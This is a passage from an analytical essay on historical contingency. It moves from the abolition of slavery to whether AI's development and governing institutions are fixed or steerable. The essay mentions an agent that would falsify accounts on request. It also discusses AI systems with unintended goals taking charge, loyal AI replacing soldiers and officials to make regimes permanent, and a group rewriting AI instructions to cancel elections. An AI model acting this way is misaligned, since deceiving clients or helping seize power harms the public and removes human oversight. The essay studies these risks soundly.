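The Netherlands is a useful comparison because it was rich and commercial but never had a mass movement against slavery. It ended slavery in its Caribbean colonies in 1863, thirty years after Britain's act. Drescher uses the Dutch case to show that capitalism alone did not produce abolitionism. However, the Netherlands industrialised late, so the case is weaker evidence about industrial societies. Historians also cannot tell how much longer the Dutch would have waited if Britain and France had still allowed slavery.

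### Abolition outside the British Empire

If abolition was convergent, it should have arisen in several places that did not get the idea from Britain.

| Place | What happened | Connection with the British campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Passed a gradual abolition law in 1780 | Came before the campaign, but Quakers in America and Britain were in close contact |
| Saint-Domingue, later Haiti | Enslaved people revolted in 1791 and won emancipation in 1793 | Independent; British troops invaded and tried to preserve slavery |
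| Russia | The tsar freed the serfs in 1861 | Largely independent, though serfdom differed from plantation slavery |
| United States | Abolished slavery in 1865 after the Civil War | Had its own movement, with close ties to Britain's |
| Brazil | Stopped importing enslaved people in 1850 and abolished slavery in 1888 | British warships forced the end of imports; a Brazilian movement helped end slavery |
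| Saudi Arabia | Abolished slavery in 1962 | Followed years of foreign pressure |

Saint-Domingue is the clearest independent case. Enslaved people had reason to oppose slavery wherever it existed, whether or not British abolitionists campaigned against it. But most slave revolts failed, and this one succeeded during a revolution and a war that divided the island's rulers. France extended emancipation to its other colonies in 1794, and Napoleon reversed this in 1802. Emancipation survived in Haiti, where the formerly enslaved had an army, while slavery in Guadeloupe lasted until 1848.

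So opposition to slavery seems to have been more convergent than lasting legal abolition. Britain's main contribution outside its empire may have been to make abolition harder to avoid or reverse. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income each year from 1808 to 1867. Few countries could have afforded this, and an industrial power that still profited from slavery would have had little reason to suppress the trade.

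### How much the length of the delay matters

Suppose the institution is the ban on slavery throughout the Americas, which began in 1888, and the event is the British campaign. The table gives Con, the share of the ban's duration that depended on the campaign, under three assumptions about what would have happened without it. One column covers the years from 1888 to 2026, and the other covers 1,000 years, on the assumption that the ban will last that long.

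| Without the British campaign | Con, 1888 to 2026 | Con, 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery ends 30 years later | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Slavery ends 100 years later | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Equal chances that slavery ends 100 years later or lasts throughout the period | 0.86 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the expected loss over 1,000 years is half of 100 years plus half of 1,000 years, or 550 years.

A fixed delay in abolition matters less as the period grows longer, but a chance that slavery would never have ended continues to matter. Even a 10 percent chance of permanent slavery, with a 90 percent chance of a 30-year delay, gives a Con of about 0.13 over 1,000 years, about four times the score if a 30-year delay were certain. The dispute over abolition's long-run contingency is therefore mainly about whether slavery could have lasted indefinitely.

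Brown and Drescher's research mostly concerns how easily the British campaign could have failed to appear or succeed. It makes a delay of several decades quite plausible. The case that slavery would have been permanent is much weaker, because every later revolt, reform movement and economic change would also have had to fail to end it. Tetlock and Lebow's experiments are a reason for caution, because Brown's detailed account may make a world without the movement seem too likely, and a general theory like Morris's may make it seem too unlikely.

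### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

The prices of enslaved people could show how long slaveholders expected slavery to last. The price of a young enslaved woman partly reflected the value owners put on her future children, which depended on slavery surviving for decades. If owners had expected slavery to end soon, the price of young women should have fallen relative to that of men. Historians could compare prices in Brazil, Cuba and the American South before each faced a serious threat of abolition. Stable relative prices would suggest that owners saw no economic decline coming, though they could have been wrong.

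Researchers could use records of antislavery societies to separate the effects of industrialisation from those of British influence. For each region, they would date the first society or petition, the growth of factories and towns, and the earliest known contact with British or Quaker campaigners. If movements regularly arose in industrial regions without such contact, abolition would look convergent. If movements nearly always followed contact, whether or not the region had industrialised, MacAskill's argument for contingency would be stronger.

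Unread letters from members of Parliament in 1806 and 1807 could provide the kind of test that Gill and colleagues propose. Williams's explanation predicts frequent discussion of surplus sugar and the planters' debts, while Brown's predicts more discussion of religion and national honour. Supporters of each view could publish their predictions before anyone read the letters. Private letters would be more informative than speeches because politicians sometimes hide their motives in public.

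The best direct evidence on whether slavery could have lasted in a modern economy may come from the Persian Gulf, where it survived into the age of oil. Government papers from Saudi Arabia and its neighbours might show whether officials were already planning to end slavery or acted only because foreign governments insisted. If local employers were already replacing enslaved workers with wage labour, slavery would be less likely to have lasted long without that pressure. If slavery was still growing with oil wealth when foreign pressure ended it, the idea that it could have lasted for centuries would be much harder to dismiss.

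## Is the technical course of AI fixed?

Few people now think abolition was inevitable, but many think new technology is, because someone will build whatever is possible and profitable. An AI capability, such as finding security flaws in software, may be certain to arrive at some point. But its timing, and whether other capabilities come first, may still be open. Its form may be open too, including whether anyone can download it and whether it works alone or assists a person.

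The jet engine shows that an inventor can affect when a technology arrives even if it would have arrived without him. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain invented it independently in the 1930s, so the world would have had jets even if one of them had not. But von Ohain's engine first flew in August 1939 and Whittle's in May 1941, so without von Ohain the first jet flight might have come about 20 months later, a delay that could matter a great deal in wartime.

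### Inventions with more than one inventor

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any single inventor. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, gives some famous examples. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray, who was also developing a telephone, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

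This is good evidence that removing one inventor rarely prevents an invention, but poor evidence of how often people miss an invention altogether, because the list leaves out inventions that only one person made and those that nobody made. Suppose the preconditions exist for many possible inventions, and people find each one independently and at random. The table shows what would happen with different average numbers of inventors per invention.

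| Average number of inventors per possible invention | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more make it | Missed inventions for every 148 with several inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | About 1,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | About 200 |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | About 9 |

A list of 148 inventions with more than one inventor is consistent with every row. To find the right row, researchers would also have to count the inventions with a single inventor. These outnumber the others by more than three to one in the top row but are far fewer in the bottom row. AI research today is probably closer to the bottom row, since several rich companies are pursuing the same goals.

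Simultaneous inventors also tend to start from the same preconditions. Bell and Gray both built on the telegraph, so their race shows that the telephone didn't depend on Bell, but not that a world without telegraphs would have had telephones in the 1870s. And two people can invent the same thing in different forms. Kilby joined the parts of his circuit with fine wires, while Noyce's design used metal connections laid directly onto silicon, which made mass production practical.

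### Why competitors build the same things

Multiple invention helps explain why a technology appears, but not why people adopt it. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. People can choose among many technologies, but because of military and economic competition, those who choose less effective ones lose wars or customers, or they copy the winners. This is much the same process as Turchin's selection between societies, applied to technology.

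Dafoe accepts that people make real choices, and argues that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. A study of one design team will find many decisions that could have gone another way, while a study of a century of rivalry between states will find that competition removed most of the alternatives. Competition is therefore a strong reason to expect that a very useful capability will arrive and spread. It is a weaker reason to expect a particular form, because it doesn't favor either of two forms that work equally well.

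The 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written* goes further, predicting that people will invent much the same things "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way" whatever anyone chooses now, as quoted in a reply published by the Cosmos Institute. The essay comes from Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. According to Fortune, the people behind Mechanize include Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at the research group Epoch AI.

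Mechanize's essay treats the arrival, order and form of new technologies as fixed, but leaves the date open. Mechanize argues that companies have no real choice between AI tools that help workers and agents that replace them, because the agents will be so much more useful that someone will build them. It argues that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to begin it.

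Mechanize's founders have a business reason to like this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. The argument is strongest for the broad claim that someone will automate any job that AI can do more cheaply. It is much weaker for the claim that this will happen "in roughly the same way". Two AI agents could both replace an accountant, even if one would falsify the accounts on request and the other would refuse. Mechanize could call them roughly the same technology, but the difference might matter to the accountant's clients.

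Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, by a technology ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, describes a popular version of the inevitability argument, in which people who resist AI are as hopeless as the hand weavers who resisted mechanical looms. The ethicist calls the argument misleading. One problem with the comparison is that the weavers failed, and a fair test would also include technologies that people managed to stop.

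### Technologies that societies declined or delayed

The research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. A related table, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and no country has tried it on a large scale. In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

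Geoengineering is a poor analogy for AI. A cooler planet would benefit everyone, so a country that paid for geoengineering would get only part of the gain, whereas an AI company can charge its customers. Most of geoengineering's estimated value also lies decades ahead, so governments have not yet had to resist the strongest temptation to use it.

Nuclear power is more informative because similar countries made opposite choices. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. Italy turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and closed its last reactor in 1990. Italy could do this because it had substitutes, including electricity imported from France. Likewise, a country that refused to develop AI could still buy it from abroad. Italy's decision lasted for decades, but it affected where people used the technology rather than whether it existed.

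Biologists accepted a shorter delay in 1974, when a group of them asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists agreed on precautions at a conference in 1975, and the American government issued guidelines in 1976, before regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982. The pause probably delayed the technology by a year or two at most.

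These cases refute the claim that large incentives always prevail, but they don't show how often restraint works. AI Impacts looked specifically for cases of restraint, just as Ogburn and Thomas looked for inventions with several inventors.

### Two refutations in one month

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic produced a multiple invention when each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that every algorithm for a logic problem called 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. The problem is to decide whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that all of the formula's conditions hold, where each condition involves at most three variables.

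Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. The main part is 2 raised to a power proportional to

n × log log n / √(log n)

For large enough n, this power is smaller than cn however small c is, so the conjecture is false.

OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), appeared the next day. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens (words or parts of words) and no human input. Anthropic describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent.

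If OpenAI had never run its model, the world would probably have learned of the refutation about a day later, so it didn't depend on either OpenAI or Anthropic alone. Nobody had managed it in the previous 27 years, so such close timing suggests a common cause. The obvious candidate is that both companies' models had recently become good enough.

The two companies are less separate than the Aztecs and the Spanish were. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies train similar kinds of neural network on similar chips, and their models learn from much of the same published mathematics. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including one from 2024 on two related conjectures and another from a 2026 conference. Both algorithms also count a formula's solutions, although checking whether it has any would have been enough. This may be because counting is a natural approach to the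 problem, or because both models learned from the same papers. This is Galton's problem again, and the pair may amount to little more than one independent case.

Inevitability is also easier to argue for in mathematics than in most fields. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT was always possible, whatever anybody wanted, and the only open questions were when and how it would be discovered. No comparable fact determines whether an AI agent asks for permission before it spends someone's money.

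### The three-month gap

Companies can also reach the same capability one after another. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models, which companies sell access to but don't let people download. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index.

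On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. Other major open models trailed by 71 to 175 days at release.

The exact numbers depend on the tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one set of benchmarks for models from different years, because each benchmark suits the period it was designed in. Estimates of the gap differ. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, writes that it was more than a year until Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, cut it to about four months. But Raschka estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, was only 130 days behind.

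If the leading company held back a capability, the delay could be shorter than three months, because another closed developer may be only weeks behind and, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

It could also be much too short, because the followers may be learning from the leader. American companies accuse Chinese ones of *distillation*, training a model on the output of a stronger one. If this is how the followers keep up, they would slow down whenever the leader did. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but it copied an American design supplied by spies, so the gap doesn't show how long Soviet scientists would have needed alone.

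Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress, which it attributes to its own changes to the model's architecture. She Zongming adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even though American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is only weak evidence of independence. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Anything that K3 had learned from American models would still be in the new model.

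Maier also describes a choice about the form a model takes. Moonshot's model came close to the leading models in general ability, but before releasing the weights, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws) and deliberately reduced it. The reduction may not last, since people who download the weights can try to train the ability back in.

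### What a three-month delay changes

As an illustration, suppose a developer decides to build a capability that then lasts 100 years. If it had held back, another developer would have supplied the same capability three months later. The share of the capability's duration that depended on the decision is

Con = ΔT / T = 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025

By this measure, the first developer hardly matters. But Con counts only time, and a short delay can be valuable if safeguards arrive during it. Suppose a safeguard will be ready at some point in the next 12 months, with every date equally likely, and the capability is about to arrive. A three-month delay then gives a 25 percent chance that the safeguard comes first. Suppose also that the capability is worth one unit a year, and that releasing it without the safeguard brings a 4 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out the whole century's value. The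 delay costs 0.25 units, but on average it saves

0.25 × 0.04 × 100 = 1 unit

which is four times the cost.

This result depends on the safeguard arriving on the same date whether or not a developer holds back the new capability. If engineers need the capability to build or test the safeguard, holding back delays both and has no benefit. The delay could even do harm if the next developer is less careful than the one that held back.

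The calculation also covers only one developer holding back, and the effect of several holding back isn't the sum of their separate effects. Suppose five developers work independently, and each has a constant chance of success per month and would take 15 months on average if it worked alone.

| Developers who hold back | Average wait for the capability | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | None |
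| One | 3.75 months | 0.75 months |
| Two | 5 months | 2 months |
| Four | 15 months | 12 months |
| All five | No arrival while they hold back | As long as they hold back |

Any one developer that held back would delay the capability by less than a month, but all five together could delay it for as long as they liked. "If we don't build it, someone else will" can therefore be true of each developer and false of the group. The table also assumes that the developers learn nothing from one another. If they do learn from one another, each one that drops out slows the rest, and the delays are longer than the table shows.

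### Telling a fixed course from a shared one

If the course of AI is fixed, developers would follow it even without contact with one another. But they may be following the same course only because they use the same ideas, chips and data, in which case a change in any of these could redirect them all.

AI could let researchers rerun a discovery, which historians cannot do. Researchers could train copies of a model on mathematical literature with selected papers removed, then run each copy on 3-SAT hundreds of times, much as Blount and colleagues restarted their bacteria from different points in the past. If most copies refuted the hypothesis without the papers from the past ten years, the discovery would be robust. If they succeeded only when their training data included one particular paper from 2024, the discovery would have been contingent on that paper. Training so many copies would be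 expensive, so researchers might have to start with smaller models and easier theorems.

The lag between open-weight models and the leading companies' models could provide another test. If the leading companies stopped publishing their methods and blocked distillation for two years, and open models built on entirely new bases still trailed by about three months, their developers would not need the leaders' work to keep pace. If the lag grew steadily instead, that would mean the others' progress had depended on the leaders.

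To test whether AI capabilities arrive in a fixed order, researchers could compare developers that use different chips and training methods and have few former colleagues in common. They would choose five capabilities in advance and record when each developer reached them. Two developers would reach all five in the same order by chance once in 120 times. None of the five should be a prerequisite for another, or obviously easier, because developers would then be expected to reach them in the same order anyway.

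Testing whether the form of AI is fixed requires a longer record. Researchers could follow companies whose models are about equally capable but behave differently, for example in how readily they write exploits or act without permission. If the more cautious companies kept their customers and their rules for years, that would show that competition does not dictate the form of AI. If they repeatedly lost business until they dropped the rules, Mechanize would be right about form as well.

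## How far can deliberate action steer the institutions and values that govern AI?

Even if competition determines what AI can do, people may still be able to choose who controls it, which rules it follows and whose values it serves. The historical evidence on these choices comes from a world in which every official and soldier was human, rulers died, and new institutions usually took decades to spread. AI could speed up events, reduce the number of people who make important decisions, and make institutions last much longer. A historical finding applies to AI only if the causes of the outcome it describes would still operate after those changes.

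### Which findings carry over

Competition has favoured some institutions over others, but slowly. In the earlier illustration, an institution with a five-point survival advantage took 50 centuries to spread from 10 to 70 percent of polities. If AI companies or AI-run states competed in rounds of a year instead of a century, the same spread would take 50 years. People could also copy an entire successful AI-run organisation, including its staff, which nobody can do with a society.

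But AI could also weaken selection by leaving few competitors. If five developers have equally good rules, and a copy of a random survivor replaces each one that fails, each set of rules has a one in five chance of eventually taking over by luck. If a single power dominates, selection between competitors stops.

AI may also make a society's strength depend less on its values. Morris argued that farming societies accepted kings partly because hierarchy suited farming. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. If such systems worked equally well whatever goals their owners gave them, a society's values would have little effect on whether it outcompeted others.

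Sterelny's argument that command makes a society's path fragile should apply even more strongly to AI than to armies. A general's order has no effect if the soldiers refuse it, and a king who goes too far may be deposed by his own officers. A leader whose AI systems obeyed every order would face neither check. AI could instead make leaders less important, for example by helping legislators and journalists scrutinise them. And if one leader gained secure control, the fragility would end, because nobody else could redirect the society afterwards.

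The close referendums suggest that a narrowly decided vote can matter for a century, apparently because people lose interest once it is over. People seem unlikely to lose interest in AI soon, so early AI rules may not last as long. Faster change could also make them shorter-lived. If the 50-year half-life of a referendum's effect depends on how much the world changes rather than how many years pass, change at ten times the speed would cut it to five years. But a rule that AI systems enforce automatically could last without anyone paying attention to it.

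### How AI could make institutions permanent

*Lock-in* is a state in which an institution or set of values has become very hard to change for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues define it by uncertainty about the future, with many long-run outcomes plausible before lock-in and far fewer afterwards. Their definition includes cases where a ruler could change the rules at any time but almost certainly never will. They argue that AGI would make lock-in feasible, but say much less about how likely it is.

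The first step in their argument is that AI could preserve goals exactly. Writing preserves only what the writers thought to put down, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma that a new technology creates. But an institution could store an entire AI mind that understood the founders' goals and could answer such questions. Computers can also correct copying errors by comparing copies. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, independently of the others, and the computer follows the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong 0.03 percent of the time, and with nine copies, about once in 80 million.

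The second step is to keep AI systems acting on those goals. An AI's goals might gradually change as it learns from experience. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each hard case, give it only the information it needs, and follow its judgement. It could also take a majority vote among many copies, or keep its AI systems away from situations that might change their values.

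All this requires solving the *alignment problem*, which is how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it yet. They add that even if it stays unsolved, ordinary politics might not return, because AI systems with unintended goals could end up in charge.

The third step is to remove the things that have ended past regimes.

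| What ended past regimes | Example | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | Soviet and Chinese policies changed when new leaders took over | AI systems need not die, and better medicine might stop human ageing |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant power could control new inventions, and eventually there would be few left to make |
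| Rebellion | Soldiers and officials launched coups | Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials |

Ending death might change less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years without ageing.

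Removing most of the causes would not be enough either. Political institutions in the Seshat regions lasted 500 years on average, which implies about a 0.2 percent chance of ending each year. If the four causes in the table contributed equally, eliminating three would raise the average only to 2,000 years. The annual risk would have to be about 0.00007 percent, roughly 3,000 times lower than in the past, for an institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

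Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because one willing to give up growth and new technology could avoid most pressures to change. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, though they are sure only that the probability is at least 20 percent. They are less sure that a society could keep AI systems' values from drifting than that it could store data or suppress rivals.

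Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because transformative AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named this kind of lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later made a much more thorough case, but no experiment has tested its central claim, and nobody has run an AI-based institution for even a decade.

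### Lasting influence without perfect control

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill responds to the objection that the effects of anything we do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, will eventually fade. He argues that past upheaval doesn't imply endless upheaval, much as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest in one slot.

The essay adds several ways for early choices to persist. People may be able to design the preferences of the next generation, so that a dictator's subjects would sincerely support the regime. They may also be able to make their own beliefs permanent. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. Lock-in could also happen without a world government, because two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify what the other's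 systems were designed to do.

A group wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. It might secure power for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". This leads to permanent control only if each stage is less likely to fail than the one before. If every stage has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of completing ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is 35 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero with each further stage. If the risk of failure starts at 10 percent and halves at every stage, the group has an 81 percent chance of staying in power forever.

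MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have steered the very distant future. They wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and those values have survived in a modified form for more than two centuries. If the United States wins the race to build superintelligence and creates AI-enforced institutions based on those values, the founders will have had a lasting effect in a direction they would have liked. But this example includes only the values that survived. The founders also protected slavery in the Constitution, and those protections did not last. Someone in 1790 would have had trouble predicting which provisions would last.

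Overall, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. For example, if only two futures were possible, one good and one bad, and each now had a 50 percent chance, the variance would fall by a third if events this century moved the chance of the good future to either 79 or 21 percent. The estimate is a personal judgement. It leaves two-thirds of the variance for later centuries, so it is less extreme than the word "lock-in" may suggest.

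### Whether values would converge without steering

If people would come to share good values anyway, steering would matter much less. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this is unlikely. They accept that much of the world has moved towards liberal and democratic values over the past two centuries, but offer three explanations that give little reason to expect the trend to continue:

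- The spread of liberal values may have been contingent. If China had industrialised first or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, other values might have spread instead.
- Modern economies may reward liberal values, much as Morris argues. That could stop once human labour has no economic value.
- Trade and the risk of war may push countries to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

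These explanations, like those in the historical dispute, appeal to accident, competition and imitation. Since we can't tell from the historical evidence how much each contributed, we can't confidently assume the trend will continue in a world with very different technology.

Current agreement may also be shallow. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, because these help with almost any goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one side wants the future to keep recognisably human values, and the other wants successors radically unlike us. Both want to avoid an AI catastrophe but might disagree profoundly about what should happen next.

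Better advice from AI might not help. If there is an objectively correct morality, people who learned it might find it so strange that they would refuse to act on it. If there isn't one, people who start with different values have little reason to reach the same conclusions. AI could correct factual mistakes in either case, but many people, like politicians now, might want advisers who take their existing values for granted.

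Wealth does not reliably make people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that.

They are more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. MacAskill had earlier put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. The arguments in this essay led him to raise that estimate to between 5 and 10 percent.

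These percentages depend on an assumption from an earlier essay in the series that only a narrow range of futures is close to the best possible. Someone who thinks many different free and prosperous societies would be about equally good can accept every doubt about convergence and still see much less need for steering.

### Objections to steering

Competition may override early choices. If a country gives its AI strict values that slow it down, and a rival doesn't, the rival may end up setting the rules for both. MacAskill and Moorhouse list such evolutionary forces among the things that could stop people from choosing their future at all. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an already dominant power, with any number of loyal AI systems, could suppress rivals before they became dangerous. That is a good answer for the period after one power has won, but it doesn't protect careful developers before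 then, when their caution could affect who wins.

Others doubt that AI will transform society so suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will take decades to adopt powerful AI throughout the economy, as they did with electricity. AI has improved very quickly since the paper appeared, but their argument is mainly about how fast organisations change. If they are right, there will be many chances to correct early mistakes, and a single decision this decade is less likely to be final. They also warn against putting AI in a few hands for the sake of safety, since that would create the concentrated power that lock-in requires.

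Another worry is that nobody can foresee the effects of a lasting change. Any industrial growth that followed the French reforms in Germany, for example, was largely unintended. MacAskill points out that most people who raise this doubt still want to prevent AI from taking over. Since an AI civilisation would probably keep growing after a takeover, they already assume we can tell which of two very long futures is better. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks all such predictions are hopeless, but it is much easier to predict that losing control to AI would be bad than to predict which voting rule for an AI regulator will work best in 200 years.

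The case for lock-in rests on AI removing the causes of change, so it doesn't need historical proof that early institutions usually have long effects. History offers little such proof, since Conley and Kelly's tests left few well-known cases of persistence statistically secure. Better studies of Peru or Prussia could neither confirm nor refute the case for lock-in. The relevant evidence would be about AI, such as whether a system's goals stay the same through years of learning.

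People who try to steer these institutions and values should worry most that they might succeed with the wrong values. A government that could have locked in its moral views in 1700 would probably have locked in slavery. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that past reforms often succeeded because the victims organised and protested. Chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds never to complain. Finnveden and colleagues agree that lock-in could be catastrophic if the values are bad, but they think some stability may be necessary to stop others from locking in bad values.

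### The rules of 2026

None of the main AI rules and agreements of 2026 comes close to lock-in. For example, the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amendment came into force on 27 July. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

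A majority of the European Parliament or a large enough group of national governments could have stopped the postponement, and the duties would then have applied on time. The same bodies could restore an earlier date or delay the duties again, but either change would require a new law. If the duties begin in December 2027 and last for 50 years, the 16-month delay will have removed less than 3 percent of the time they could have been in force. As with abolition, the delay would matter far more if it meant that the reform never happened.

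The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is easier to abandon. In the text of Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. They also promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no penalties, so a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation.

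Each country and company could decide on its own whether to sign, and several important ones refused. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks effective enforcement, and it contains no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies that signed. The Dutch government's list has nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the company Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı reported that the declaration remains open to new signatories, so the list may keep changing.

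The part of the Paris Call most likely to last may be its signatories' agreement to work on common technical standards for testing models and to publish results in a standard format. Once companies have built their tests around a standard and regulators have learned to read the results, switching becomes hard, as it did for typists who had learned QWERTY. An early choice about what to test could therefore last longer than the declaration itself.

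The talks between the United States and China depend on the fewest people. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit left competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

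Either president could have refused, and either could end the arrangement without asking a legislature. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Sterelny would expect this kind of command decision to be fragile.

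But the idea behind the agreement may be less contingent than the agreement itself. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two different American presidents accepted similar principles within about two years. This suggests that the shared interest in avoiding an accidental war matters more than who holds office, though two agreements with the same Chinese leader are too few to be sure. A better test would be whether the principle survives a change of leader in China, or a crisis in which one side would gain by letting its weapons act faster than humans can.

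### Fixing an outcome or keeping choices open

Early rules could last, and the people who write them could be wrong, so many people who worry about lock-in would rather protect later choices than pick a final outcome. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. AI systems might, for example, prevent coups and enforce election results but have no say over what voters choose.

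An invented example shows when waiting is better. Suppose a government has to choose between two constitutions for a world with AGI. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one 20, and the government has a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly today. Fixing the choice now is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68

Suppose further debate would raise the chance of choosing correctly to 85 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone seizes power in the meantime and leaves a future worth nothing. Waiting is then worth

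0.9 × (0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 20) = 79

Waiting remains the better choice until the risk of a seizure reaches about 23 percent, provided that debate improves the decision. If people would be no wiser later, any risk of a seizure would make waiting the worse choice. Doubts about moral convergence therefore weaken both the case for keeping choices open and the case for relying on good values to emerge without help. But they don't justify fixing an outcome now, because the people fixing it would have no better claim to the right values than anyone else.

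Keeping choices open is also a form of steering, because someone has to decide who can vote, whether digital minds count as citizens, and which changes are too dangerous to allow even if a majority wants them. If a small group could rewrite the instructions of an AI system strong enough to protect elections from every attempted coup, that group could use the system to cancel elections.

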